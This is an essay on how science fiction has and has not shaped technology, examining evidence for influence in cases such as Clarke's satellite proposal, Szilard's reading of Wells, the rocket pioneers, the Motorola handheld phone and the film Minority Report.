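# How science fiction has shaped technology policy and engineering choices

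## How to tell whether a story shaped a technology

Science fiction is fiction built around science or technology that did not exist when the work was made. It includes novels, magazine stories, films, television series and the near-future war stories that some armed forces now commission. People have long credited it with real-world effects. Engineers name a book they read as children, journalists trace a gadget to a television prop, and officials recall a president who asked questions after watching a film. Similar claims now appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. Companies train language models on huge amounts of text, including stories about rogue machines, and some funders pay for new stories in the hope of changing how people build and govern AI.

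Claims that a story shaped a technology are easy to make but hard to check, partly because people use the word "influence" for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of influence

In the plainest sense, a story shapes a technology by supplying an idea, as when somebody reads about a device and then builds it. Films can do this by showing the machine at work, a depiction that the film scholar David Kirby calls a diegetic prototype.

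A story can also draw a person into a field, even if it doesn't describe a workable technology. John R. Pierce, who directed communications research at Bell Telephone Laboratories and did much of the early thinking about satellites, read the magazine *Amazing Stories* as a teenager. *J.R. Pierce and Satellites* (2002), a radio commentary, quotes his recollection of entering a world where spaceships and radio through space "were commonplace".

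Stories can also set agendas, drawing decision-makers' attention to an issue without settling what they decide. Howard McCurdy, in a book on space and the American imagination, argued that the US space programme owed its rise partly to writers who set out to prepare the public for space flight. McCray quotes him approvingly in *Innovation via Science Fiction*. Public expectations of space flight may lead to funding for rockets, but they don't determine technical choices such as the orbit.

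Finally, framing means supplying the words and images people use to understand an issue. *What fiction does within and outside technoscience* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert, 2026) gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who said when he introduced Amazon's delivery drones that they looked like science fiction but were not. Bezos was relying on his audience's familiarity with the genre, and his remark is no evidence of where the drone's design came from.

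The first meaning gets most of the press coverage but probably has the fewest real cases. Bassett, Steinmueller and Voss (2013), in *Better Made Up*, a working paper for the British innovation foundation Nesta, surveyed the research on science fiction and innovation and concluded that direct transfer from story to invention is "the exception rather than the rule". They found that fiction far more often gives people a way to describe work already under way, as when researchers on stealth materials refer to Harry Potter's invisibility cloak. They also found that writers take ideas from laboratories, engineers take them back in altered form, and later writers start from the result.

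The three authors built a database of 280 fictional objects, but they chose objects that had been prominent in fiction, so the database can't be used to calculate a success rate. McCray, a historian of technology, found the paper somewhat disappointing because it gave no specific, well-grounded cases of productive exchange between fiction and innovation. The finding is best treated as the informed judgement of people who looked for links and came back doubtful about the simplest kind. Turney (2013), in a companion review for Nesta, asked more precisely whether imagining a technology makes it more likely, makes it easier, or changes the form it takes. Each of these questions is about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if nobody had written the story.

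### The satellite that Clarke did or did not invent

The communications satellite is the most common example, and it is unusually well documented. In the popular account, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought of it and engineers then built it.

The first problem is that Clarke made his proposal in a technical article, not in fiction. He wrote the four-page *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (Clarke, 1945) for the radio magazine *Wireless World* while he was a radar officer in the Royal Air Force. He proposed three crewed space stations about 22,000 miles above the equator, where an orbit takes exactly one day. Each station would therefore appear motionless in the sky and could relay radio and television to the half of the globe beneath it. He gave longitudes for the three stations and estimated the transmitter power.

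In his foreword to Tedeschi's *Live Via Satellite* (1989), Clarke claimed only to have written the first detailed technical account of a worldwide relay system, an account he had sold for $40. He did not claim to have invented the geostationary orbit. According to Caltech, the idea of such satellites goes back to the late 1920s.

Fiction may have influenced Clarke's proposal itself. Pierce reminded Clarke of George O. Smith's stories, published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1942 and 1943, about a crewed station that relayed messages between Earth and Venus when the sun blocked direct radio. Clarke had read and enjoyed them, and he thought it "quite possible that they had an unconscious influence" on him. Bassett and colleagues make this modest claim look stronger by describing Smith's station as a satellite in geosynchronous orbit around Venus. It was an artificial planet orbiting the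 sun, which is much less like what Clarke proposed.

Clarke joked that his article had advanced satellite communication by about 15 minutes. Whalen, in *Communications Satellites*, a history essay for NASA, judges that the article "apparently had little lasting effect" and credits Pierce with perhaps the first careful look at the engineering options and finances. In a 1954 speech and a 1955 article, Pierce estimated that a satellite could carry 1,000 telephone calls at once, compared with 36 for the first transatlantic telephone cable. He reached his proposal independently of Clarke, according to *On John R. Pierce, Or The Satellite Has Two Daddies* (2011).

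Harold Rosen, who led the Hughes Aircraft team that built Syncom, the first geosynchronous satellites, seems not to have needed Clarke either. Guy Gugliotta, who interviewed him for Smithsonian magazine's *Spin Doctors*, reports that Rosen knew nothing of Clarke's scheme for using that orbit when he began in 1959. A colleague showed Rosen a paper by Pierce and Rudolf Kompfner on satellites in low orbits. Rosen thought the low-orbit approach sloppy, and his colleague Don Williams already wanted a geosynchronous orbit. Rosen was recalling this fifty years later, and inventors like to be original, so his account deserves as much skepticism as an inventor's memory of being inspired by a story.

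Bassett and colleagues offer one direct link. They write that Robert Haviland, a US Navy reserve officer, noticed Clarke's article and wrote an internal memo in favour of a space station. But Haviland wrote the memo that started the Navy's satellite studies on 10 August 1945, and Clarke's article came out in October. In 1969 Haviland recalled seeing an earlier letter from Clarke, printed in *Wireless World* in February 1945, which also suggested satellites as relays. Clarke may therefore have influenced the Navy's project, but the evidence is a memory 24 years old, and the Navy dropped the project in 1948 without building a satellite.

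### Why most ideas have several parents

The sociologist Robert Merton gave a general reason to doubt claims that a single book shaped a technology. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed to thousands of cases in which scientists had made the same discovery without knowing of each other's work. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 in 1922. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, mentions the famous case of Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who applied for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time. Merton argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are paying attention to the problem. In an earlier paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he went further and called all discoveries multiples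 "in principle", which would mean that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

A novel can matter a great deal to an inventor who got an idea from it and still have very little effect on the technology. If three other people who had never read the book were close to the same idea, then without the novel the device would have arrived a little later under someone else's name. Clarke applied this reasoning to his own work, writing that if he had not published in 1945, someone else would have done so by 1950 at the latest.

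One reason not to rely too heavily on Merton is his own warning that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has properly identified. Historians know who made a discovery, but they seldom know how many others worked on the problem and failed, so they cannot say how many people it takes. If the number of people matters, a story that leads more young people into rocketry could hasten a discovery even if it contains no usable ideas.

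Second, Clarke and Pierce worked independently of each other but not of science fiction. Both read the magazines, and Pierce wrote for them. NASA's *March 1952* records that he published an article on space communications in *Astounding* in March 1952 under the pen name J. J. Coupling. Bassett and colleagues use Merton to argue that science fiction is part of the common "air" that innovators breathe. Multiple discovery therefore weakens claims about one book's influence but has little effect on claims about the whole genre. Claims about the genre are much harder to test, because a test would need a group of rocket engineers who grew up without science fiction.

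### A ladder of evidence

Evidence for influence comes in grades. From weakest to strongest:

1. A retrospective anecdote is an account of influence that somebody first gives after the outcome is known, often somebody with an interest in it. Clarke's remark about Smith's stories belongs here, and so does Rosen's denial that he knew of Clarke.
2. A contemporaneous record of exposure is a document from the time, such as a diary entry or a letter, from which we can tell that the person had met the story before acting. Pierce's 1952 article places him in the pages of *Astounding* before his satellite proposal, though it does not tell us which stories he had read.
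3. A record that links the story to the decision is a memo, patent file or hearing transcript in which the people deciding bring up the story themselves. Members of Congress did this with the film *WarGames* (1983) when they held hearings on computer break-ins.
4. A comparison with cases where the story was absent looks at similar inventors, countries or experimental subjects who never met the story, and asks what they did instead. Only this bears directly on the counterfactual.

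The evidence for the satellite case is weak on the third rung. On the fourth, it counts against the popular version, because Rosen apparently arrived at the idea of using the orbit without the article.

Even the stronger kinds of evidence need care. A legislator who decided how to vote weeks earlier may cite a film because it makes for a good speech. Comparison groups differ in more than whether they saw the film. The evidence needed also depends on the kind of influence claimed. Reading the documents is often enough to show framing, because the borrowed words are on the page. Showing that a story supplied an idea requires evidence that the inventor did not already have it, which a diary entry about enjoying a novel does not provide.

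### The stories nobody remembers

Science fiction writers have described an enormous number of machines. If they had described a thousand, and one in fifty came to resemble something real through luck alone, there would be twenty striking "predictions" that had influenced nothing. People would write articles about those twenty and forget the other 980. William Gibson, whose novel *Neuromancer* (1984) made the word "cyberspace" famous, told an interviewer that writers like him are "almost always wrong" and that his version is nothing like the actual internet.

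The same selective memory applies within a single text. People remember the orbit Clarke proposed for his stations but forget that the stations had crews. Gugliotta points out that the astronauts' main job was changing burned-out vacuum tubes, which the transistor made unnecessary.

Selection bias also affects testimony. Journalists interview the engineer who loved a space serial and went on to build a spacecraft, but not the thousands who loved the same serial and went into unrelated careers.

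A work can gain a reputation for early influence long after it was published. *The prophet business* (Skogerboe and Baneke, 2025), a study of how Clarke became the "prophet of the Space Age", found that his 1945 article drew little attention until the years after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, when it became a main piece of evidence for his foresight. When *Wireless World* reprinted the article in 1991, it commented that the piece had "created a sensation" in 1945, but Clarke wrote to the editors that he could not recall any reaction at all.

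Sometimes a writer who predicts an outcome has also helped bring it about. Clarke predicted in 1962 that most large cities would see live television from the 1964 Tokyo Olympics, and a Syncom satellite did carry the opening ceremony across the Pacific. By his own account, he had suggested that target at a conference in October 1961, after hearing the idea in conversation. He said the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory liked it and passed it to Vice President Lyndon Johnson, who put it in a speech the next evening. If his account is right, Clarke played a small part in setting the agenda, so the broadcast is poor evidence of his ability to predict technology.

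### What an anecdote is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how little an anecdote should change our belief that a story shaped a technology. The formula combines how likely the influence seemed beforehand (the prior), how likely the evidence would be if the influence was real, and how likely the same evidence would be if it was not.

Belief after the evidence = (prior × chance of the evidence if real) ÷ (prior × chance if real + (1 − prior) × chance if not real)

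The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that, before we hear any anecdote, the chance that a novel inspired an inventor is 20%. If it did, the chance that an anecdote saying so would be going around is high, perhaps 90%. But inventors enjoy telling such stories, reporters ask for them and publishers print them on covers, so the chance of hearing one when the novel had no influence might be 60%. Hearing the anecdote therefore raises the probability that the novel inspired the inventor from 20% to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%.

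Now suppose a historian finds a memo, dated before the decision, that names the novel as a source. Such memos are scarce even when the influence is real, so we assume a 50% chance of finding one if the novel influenced the decision and a 5% chance if it did not. Starting from the same prior of 20%, the probability of influence rises to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.04), or about 71%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 1.5 to 1 for the anecdote and 10 to 1 for the memo. The anecdote is weak evidence, even from a perfectly honest teller, because we would probably have heard it whether or not the story shaped the technology.

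A failed search is also evidence. If the historian searches the files and finds no memo, the probability of influence falls from 20% to about 12% on the same figures. This weakens the claim but is far from refuting it, since half of the genuine cases would have left no memo either.

People go wrong most easily by counting repetitions of one anecdote as separate evidence. Three anecdotes from witnesses who had never spoken to each other would raise the probability that a story shaped a technology from 20% to about 46%. Three articles that all go back to one interview count as one anecdote and would raise it only to 27%. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert, in an otherwise careful paper, mention in passing that *Star Trek* inspired the mobile phone and 3D printing, without saying who watched which episode or when. Their mention should not make a reader who already knew the claim more confident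 in it.

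## What inventors took from the novels they read

Some inventors left papers that name the novels they had read. The best evidence concerns Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and sent an H. G. Wells novel to an industrialist six months later. The founders of rocketry also credited novels, mostly long afterwards. Martin Cooper, whose team at Motorola built the first handheld mobile phone, has credited a television series and a comic strip, but the evidence for their influence is much weaker.

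### Szilard and *The World Set Free*

In Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, a scientist named Holsten learns in 1933 how to release the energy inside atoms. Twenty years later atomic engines replace coal and oil, the economy collapses, and a world war follows in which atomic bombs destroy the major cities.

Szilard recorded his account on tape in about 1960. In *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he recalled reading the novel in Berlin in 1932. It impressed him greatly, but he "didn't regard it as anything but fiction", and it did not make him wonder whether such things could happen. He had not yet worked in nuclear physics.

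On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were "the merest moonshine". Szilard, by then a refugee in London, read about the speech in a newspaper. He was thinking about it on a walk and, while crossing the road at Southampton Row, thought of a possible way to get that power. *Moonshine*, the opening chapter of Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), dates the walk to 12 September, but Szilard said only that it was around the time of the meeting.

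Leo Szilard's idea was to find an element that a neutron could split and that would give off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. Those two would split two more atoms, and the number of neutrons would double at every step. After 80 doublings, one neutron becomes about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. A large enough lump of the right element could therefore release an enormous amount of energy very quickly.

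Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) does not contain Szilard's neutron chain reaction, because James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932. Wells's character Holsten instead sets off a disintegration in a speck of bismuth, which turns into a radioactive gas and finally into gold. Wells also got the bombs wrong. *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), a set of research notes from AI Impacts, points out that they burn indefinitely and leave old battlefields uninhabitable. The Week's *Can science fiction spur scientific innovation?* calls the discovery of the neutron a more direct influence on Szilard than Wells, which seems clearly right as far as the physics goes.

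The same article credits fiction with Szilard's "big vision", saying he told a friend that people would one day have to leave the solar system. Szilard recalled that it was the friend, Wells's German publisher Otto Mandl, who argued in 1932 that mankind needed to leave the earth to escape endless wars. Szilard was not sure he agreed, but replied that if he ever did, he would probably go into nuclear physics, since only atomic energy could take people that far. If he remembered this correctly, he already saw atomic energy as something a physicist might work on, which fits poorly with his statement that the novel had not set him thinking.

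According to Rhodes, Leo Szilard's deepest ambition was already to save the world before he read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*. In 1928 he had read *The Open Conspiracy*, a tract in which Wells called on scientists and financiers to set up a world republic, and the next year he travelled to London to meet Wells. Because Szilard already admired Wells's politics when he read the novel, it is hard to separate the book's effect on him from the influence Wells had had for years.

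### The letter to Sir Hugo Hirst

Szilard began filing patent applications on 12 March 1934. Five days later he wrote to Sir Hugo Hirst, the head of Britain's General Electric Company, an electrical manufacturer unrelated to the American firm of that name. With the letter, which survives in his correspondence with the company (1934), Szilard enclosed a book by Wells. He recommended the first three paragraphs of the chapter "The New Source of Energy", which describe Holsten's discovery, and thought it remarkable that Wells had written them in 1914. "Of course, all this is moonshine," he added, but he had reason to believe that the writers might forecast industrial uses better than the scientists.

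This is much better evidence than the tape. It shows that Szilard had the novel in mind while he was patenting his idea, and his joke about moonshine, made within months of Rutherford's speech, links the speech to the book.

But Szilard's 1934 letter is about industrial power and does not mention bombs or secrecy. In it, he calls the other parts of the book, which include the atomic war, "rather boring". In 1960, however, he remembered everything up to the destruction of the cities as "exceedingly vivid and realistic". Perhaps he was being tactful in 1934, since he was writing to an industrialist on the Riviera who may not have wanted to read about the end of civilisation. Still, the letter doesn't show that Wells had frightened him by then.

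The sales pitch failed. By the summer Szilard was offering the company a narrower invention, a way of making artificial substitutes for medical radium. The company's researchers replied in July that it contained nothing really new and would have no practical value. They thought the process would need several thousand kilowatts to produce a tiny current of particles, and Szilard answered that their estimate of its efficiency was wrong by a factor of at least ten million. In October they apologised for crediting one of Enrico Fermi's discoveries to somebody else, but they did not change their minds about Szilard's invention.

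### Why Szilard wanted the patent kept secret

On the tape, Szilard attributed one definite effect to the novel, his wish to keep his chain-reaction patent secret. He said he knew what making it public would mean, "and I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells". He could keep it secret only by assigning it to the government, so he gave it to the British Admiralty.

Documents from the time show that Szilard sought secrecy for his patents only gradually. In May 1936 he wrote to the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft that when he first applied, in March 1934, he had vaguely thought of giving them to the Cavendish Laboratory, where Rutherford was director. He tried to hand them to a government department only later. In September 1935 he explained his ideas to army researchers at Woolwich. Coombes (1935), writing as Director of Artillery, replied that the War Department appeared to have no reason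 to keep the specification secret. Szilard then went to the Admiralty in February 1936 and warned it, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes from a study by Katja Grace, of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The Admiralty accepted the patent, which stayed secret until 1949.

Szilard's fear of bombs is on record by early 1936, but it is less certain that he got it from Wells. When a correspondent asked him in 1957 why he had wanted secrecy, he said he had been convinced that a working chain reaction could "set up violent explosions", and he did not mention Wells. He probably didn't need a novel to see the danger, because he had already worked out that neutrons might double at every step.

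Szilard may also have had a more practical motive. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says he thinks Szilard used the secret patent to get the attention of British officials, because a military patent would reach people who might fund the research. He also notes that physicists of that generation had begun to use patents to control their work and return the profits to science.

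The best evidence for Wells's influence is probably a scene in the novel. On the evening after his discovery, Holsten walks through London and wonders whether he should publish it. He imagines a secret association of wise men who would look after his work until the world was ready for it, then decides that somebody else would make the same discovery within twenty years. In his letters of 1936, Szilard proposed that a few disinterested scientists should control the patents so that they would have some influence over a "dangerous" development. The scene comes from the chapter he had recommended to Hirst. The resemblance is close and specific, though it doesn't prove influence. It also concerns what a scientist should do, which is where Szilard said the book had affected him.

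Szilard's memory was less reliable on dates. He said on the tape that Wells had put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, "the year in which it actually occurred". But Frédéric Joliot and Irène Curie announced it early in 1934, and *Nature* (1934) carried their paper on 10 February. Szilard seems to have moved the real event to fit the novel. One typed version of his story also dates the novel to 1933. That may be a typist's mistake, because the sheet is dated 1967, three years after his death, and Szilard gave the year as 1914 in his letter to Hirst. On the tape he also went straight from the patent to its transfer to the Admiralty, leaving out the army's refusal and the two years in between. People reshape stories like this without meaning to deceive, and each change makes the novelist look a little more prophetic.

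The patent did not describe a workable bomb. Szilard had no element that behaved as he needed, and, as Wellerstein points out, his design relied on types of neutron that nobody had shown to exist. On 21 December 1938 he gave up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that German chemists had split uranium. He recalled that the things Wells had predicted "appeared suddenly real to me", and on 26 January 1939 he sent a telegram to reinstate the patent.

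Szilard then tried to persuade physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on chain reactions. Wellerstein regards this campaign as far more important than the patent, because it led physicists to set up their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions long before most other physicists, which helped him act quickly. But by then he and his colleague Eugene Wigner expected a war with Germany, which would have been reason enough for secrecy.

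Rutherford discussed Wells's atomic bombs with a New Zealand reporter in 1914, according to the Herald's *Radio Activity*, but nineteen years later he still dismissed atomic power. Knowing about the novel clearly wasn't enough to persuade him. Besides knowing the novel, Szilard had just lost his country to the Nazis and had few commitments to a laboratory or an established line of research.

### The rocket pioneers

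Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in Transylvania worked out the basis of space rocketry largely independently. All three read science fiction and said it had inspired them.

Goddard's evidence is the most direct. In April 1932 he wrote to Wells that he had read *The War of the Worlds* in 1898, at sixteen, and that its realism had made "a deep impression". About a year after reading it, he decided that high-altitude research was the most fascinating problem in existence. He was a fan writing to his hero 34 years after the event, and he got his age slightly wrong. His autobiographical notes say that he read the story as a newspaper serial in January 1898, when he was fifteen. But space travel was still a distant hope when he wrote to Wells, so he was not embellishing the history of a well-known success.

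The notes also describe how Goddard climbed a cherry tree in October 1899 and imagined a machine that could go to Mars. He thought a weight whirling round a horizontal shaft, moving faster at the top than at the bottom, would lift the machine. This cannot work, as he later found out. He could not have got the idea of a rocket from Wells, because Wells's Martians arrive in cylinders fired from a giant gun. Goddard had the goal of reaching Mars about ten years before he settled on the rocket.

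Oberth recalled that he read Jules Verne's two moon novels at about eleven, again and again, until he knew them by heart. In *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865), Verne's travellers leave in a shell fired from a cannon 900 feet long, at about 11 kilometres per second. Oberth checked the speed and found it about right for escaping the earth. He also saw that the launch would kill everyone on board. The acceleration follows from the final speed v and the length of the barrel L:

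a = v² ÷ 2L = (11,000 m/s)² ÷ (2 × 274 m) ≈ 220,000 m/s²

That is more than 20,000 times the acceleration of gravity. The novel had given Oberth a problem with specific numbers, and he learned from proving Verne wrong. Oberth, too, was recalling his childhood in old age, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

Tsiolkovsky later wrote that he could not remember exactly what had led him to calculate the motion of a rocket, but that Verne had probably sown the first seeds. He also credited an 1896 pamphlet by Alexander Fyodorov, which proposed a flying machine driven by reaction. He found the pamphlet unclear, which pushed him to do the calculations himself. His 1883 manuscript *Free Space* had already described moving through a vacuum by throwing matter in the opposite direction.

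The equation he published in 1903 gives the speed a rocket can gain, ignoring gravity and air resistance:

Δv = c × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁)

Here c is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass of the rocket with its fuel, and m₁ is its mass when the fuel has run out. With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second, a rocket must weigh about 39 times as much full as empty to gain 11 kilometres per second. This requirement, which engineers had not learned from any novel, explains why they cared so much about better fuels and about building rockets in stages.

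Verne does deserve some credit for method. In the sequel, *Around the Moon*, his travellers fire rockets to change course in space, so an attentive reader could have learned that rockets work without air to push against. Many educated people still doubted this in 1920, when *The New York Times* mocked Goddard for believing it. But any physics textbook contained Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. The novels gave these three men a reason to apply that law to space travel, decades before anyone would pay them to do so.

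### Martin Cooper and the communicator

Martin Cooper has said that the comic-strip detective Dick Tracy, who got a two-way wrist radio in January 1946, when Cooper was seventeen, was the real inspiration for his handheld phone. Cooper used the phone on 3 April 1973 to call a rival at Bell Laboratories from a Manhattan pavement. A popular claim traces it to the captain's flip-open communicator in *Star Trek*, which first aired in September 1966. Cooper helped spread that claim by appearing in *How William Shatner Changed the World*, a 2005 television documentary about inventors and the series, and credited Dick Tracy in later interviews.

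Both versions are anecdotes told after the fact, though the timing favors the second. Dick Tracy's radio may itself have been based on a real device. Al Gross, an inventor of early portable radios, used to say that the cartoonist Chester Gould had seen one of his miniature sets and asked to use the idea.

Motorola's history explains most of the phone's development without either story. The company made a handheld two-way radio, the Handie-Talkie, for the US Army in the Second World War. Cooper joined in 1954 and worked on portable radios, including sets for the police. In 1947, engineers at Bell had described a cellular network, which divides a city into small areas, each with its own transmitter, so that distant areas can use the same frequencies at once. By the early 1970s Bell's parent company, AT&T, was asking the US government for radio spectrum for such a network, with car telephones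 as the main product. Motorola feared a monopoly and wanted to show officials that people would rather carry a phone than leave it in the car. Cooper's team built the prototype in about three months.

A commercial and political deadline therefore explains the date, and thirty years of radio work explains most of the parts. Fiction might still have made Cooper more confident that people would want a personal phone. But he could not have learned how to build the network from Captain Kirk's communicator, which connects directly to a spaceship and never has to pass a call between transmitters as its owner crosses a city.

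In each of these cases, the story either described a machine that could not have worked or left out the hard part. Readers took from the fiction a problem worth years of work or, in Szilard's case, perhaps an idea of how a discoverer ought to behave. A field can also advance without this help, as genetics, molecular biology and neuroscience did in the mid-twentieth century. The Week observes that writers of the genre's golden age in that period preferred spaceships, weapons and robots, and hardly ever explored those sciences.

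## Fictional machines as models for real designs

A film-maker has to show a machine that a novelist could simply name, which gives designers details to copy, such as the look of a screen, the gesture that controls it or the voice that answers. In the best-documented cases, though, an engineer already working on the technology had helped to design the fictional version, so it is hard to tell which design influenced the other.

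### How a film can work as a prototype

In *The Future Is Now*, Kirby (2010) calls such machines "diegetic prototypes", from "diegesis", the film scholar's word for the world inside a story. An adviser with a stake in a technology that lacks money or public support helps film-makers put a working version on screen. The characters need the machine and treat it as an ordinary object, and the script leaves out scenes that would make it look dangerous. If this succeeds, viewers believe that the machine is necessary, feasible and safe, and somebody pays for a real one or imitates it.

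An engineer usually needs a prototype to raise money, but needs money to build one. A film avoids this problem because the studio pays and the machine only has to work on screen. Kirby doesn't count fictional machines as prototypes if nobody hopes to build them, as with the craft that carries a crew towards the centre of the Earth in *The Core* (2003).

The medical drama *Threshold* (1981) follows the steps closely. Robert Jarvik modelled the film's artificial heart on the one he had invented. One character's body rejects a donor heart, which establishes the need for a machine. The surgeon then implants the artificial heart in a young woman, it whirs reassuringly, and she leaves hospital without complications. On 2 December 1982 surgeons in Utah gave Jarvik's heart to a real patient, Barney Clark, who lived for 112 days and never went home. Kirby shows convincingly what the advisers were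 trying to do, but he doesn't measure public opinion before and after the film. Jarvik had already built the heart and tested it in animals, so the operation might well have gone ahead without *Threshold*.

Kirby's advisers wanted different things, and some got much more than others.

| Film | Adviser | Aim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Woman in the Moon* (1929) | Hermann Oberth, rocket theorist | Money and credibility for liquid-fuel rockets | Research money from the studio, and a test rocket that never flew |
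| *Destination Moon* (1950) | Robert Heinlein, novelist and former naval engineer | Public support for an American flight to the Moon | A box-office success; he had not sought research money |
| *Threshold* (1981) | Robert Jarvik, inventor | Public acceptance of artificial hearts | The first permanent implant, a year later |
| *The Lawnmower Man* (1992) | Brett Leonard, the film's own director | Enthusiasm for virtual reality | Venture capital for his entertainment company |
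| *Mission to Mars* (2000) | Robert Zubrin, engineer | Support for his plan to settle Mars | A fee for the rights, but no crewed flight |
| *Minority Report* (2002) | John Underkoffler, computer engineer | Backers for computers controlled by gesture | A company and a defence contract |

Heinlein's intentions are the best recorded because his memos to the producers survive. In 1949 a new writer added a dude ranch and singing cowboys to the script of *Destination Moon*. Heinlein fought successfully to remove them, arguing that nobody would believe in the flight after a musical comedy. He wanted people to fly to the Moon, and he also had a meteor shower removed because it made the trip look risky, which is partly why audiences saw a safe flight. Kirby later told Byrne, in *Too Much Truth*, that it is "just manipulation" to use stories to push the public towards a single position.

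*The Lawnmower Man* fits the theory less well. Its main character uses virtual reality to try to take over the world's computers, a plot that angered people promoting the technology and did little to make it look safe. Leonard, the film's director, still raised his money, but investors may have cared less about virtual reality than about his commercial success. By Kirby's figures, the film cost $10 million and took in $150 million.

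### The rocket that worked only on film

Hermann Oberth, who had taken up rocketry after reading Jules Verne, was a theorist who had done few experiments when the director Fritz Lang hired him in 1928. Lang's first choice, the rocket publicist Max Valier, had chosen lecture tours instead. Oberth also hesitated, fearing another cartoonish picture of space travel, but Lang and the studio, Ufa, offered to pay for a real two-metre rocket to launch at the premiere.

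Oberth had less than four months to build a rocket that could climb 90 kilometres. His work caused a series of explosions, one of which nearly blinded him, and he fled Berlin before the film opened in October 1929. In the film, the rocket he designed takes off successfully. Willy Ley, the film's other rocket adviser, wrote that the scene electrified the audience, though Ley was also writing promotional articles for the film.

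Better evidence comes from 1931, when space enthusiasts showed the take-off scene at a fund-raising event. *The New York Times* reported at the time that people watched it like a newsreel. The enthusiasts were using the film in the way Kirby's theory describes.

Kirby went further in a recent interview with Ferreira, *Can 'The Martian' Get Us to Mars?*, saying that the film ultimately brought the German Rocket Society money from the military. His 2010 paper reports the studio's money but no military grant. The German army also had its own strong reason to be interested in rockets, because the Treaty of Versailles restricted its heavy guns but did not ban rockets. Unless someone finds an army file that names the film, the claim is a retrospective anecdote.

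The film's most lasting contribution may have been the countdown. Kirby told Ferreira that rocket engineers used to count upwards, and that Lang reversed the order so the audience would know when to expect the launch. Launch crews also need to know this, which is probably why a technique for building suspense became standard practice.

### The making of *Minority Report*

Steven Spielberg's *Minority Report* takes place in Washington in 2054, where the police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. Before the script was final, Spielberg brought together scientists, technologists and futurists to work out what the city would be like. The production designer Alex McDowell led the work, and the results went into a reference document called the "2054 bible".

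The experts Spielberg consulted for *Minority Report* didn't reach a consensus. In *Precog visions*, a study of the film and its press coverage, Glenhaber and Sridharan (2024) report that two urban planners could not talk him out of a city of towers. Joel Garreau, a writer who took part, recalled that any future that got in the way of the chase scenes was unacceptable. The 2054 bible was therefore a poor guide even to what its own experts expected.

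John Underkoffler had just finished a doctorate on interactive technology at MIT's Media Lab when Alex McDowell, the production designer of *Minority Report*, visited on a research tour. In the film, a detective played by Tom Cruise sorts through images on a transparent screen by moving his hands in the air. Underkoffler developed a language of gestures for these scenes, borrowing from American Sign Language, police hand commands, air traffic signals and the hand signs some music teachers use for notes. He wrote a manual and a dictionary and made training videos for the actors, although only a fraction of the language appears on screen.

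He also persuaded Spielberg to include a fault in the interface. When the detective reaches out to shake a visitor's hand, all his data slides into a corner of the screen. Kirby told Byrne that potential backers had doubted whether such an interface could follow hand movements closely enough, and that the scene made them worry instead that it would follow them too closely.

Underkoffler told Kirby that after the film came out, companies kept asking whether the interface was real and whether they could pay him to build it. He used the money to start Oblong Industries, which won a development contract from the defence company Raytheon. *The Wall Street Journal* covered the Raytheon project in 2005, but the claim that the film was crucial to it rests mainly on Underkoffler's own account.

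### Did the engineer inspire the film or the film the engineer?

Underkoffler brought his MIT research on gesture-controlled computers to *Minority Report*, and people later treated his company's product as proof that the film had foreseen the future. Richard Bolt, also at MIT, had demonstrated such a computer long before the film, in 1980. His system, "Put-That-There", let a seated user move shapes around a large screen by pointing and speaking. *Minority Report* is therefore not evidence that fiction supplied the idea for a real design, and neither is *Threshold* or *Woman in the Moon*.

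Kirby's argument is about what happens after a public demonstration, and some evidence supports it. By Underkoffler's account, people were unwilling to fund gestural interfaces before Minority Report and came looking for him afterwards. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence because it comes from one witness, who had a company to promote. The film also changed the design. Actors needed to know what each movement meant, so Underkoffler had to complete a vocabulary of gestures that a laboratory demonstration could have left half finished.

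The reply holds for Oblong but not for gesture control in general. In 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a camera that let people play video games by moving their bodies. Glenhaber and Sridharan attribute the Kinect to Underkoffler's former colleagues at the Media Lab, but Microsoft developed it with a depth sensor from the Israeli company PrimeSense. Gesture control would probably have reached the public at about the same time even if Spielberg had never hired Underkoffler.

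### What became of the film's technologies

Gesture control's largest market was living rooms, and Microsoft stopped making the Kinect in 2017. Oblong sold systems for conference rooms. Glowpoint, a video-conferencing company, bought Oblong in 2019 and took its name, then renamed itself TaoWeave in December 2025, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025). TaoWeave now keeps most of its treasury reserve in a cryptocurrency token.

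Targeted advertising did far better commercially, but it didn't copy the design in *Minority Report*, where billboards scan people's eyes and call out to them by name. Online shops were already recommending products to individual customers in 2002, when the film was released. Glenhaber and Sridharan found that none of the products journalists compared to the billboards identified people by scanning their retinas. Most tracked phones or radio tags. The film's advertisements were paid placements, on which companies including Lexus and Nokia spent a total of $25 million.

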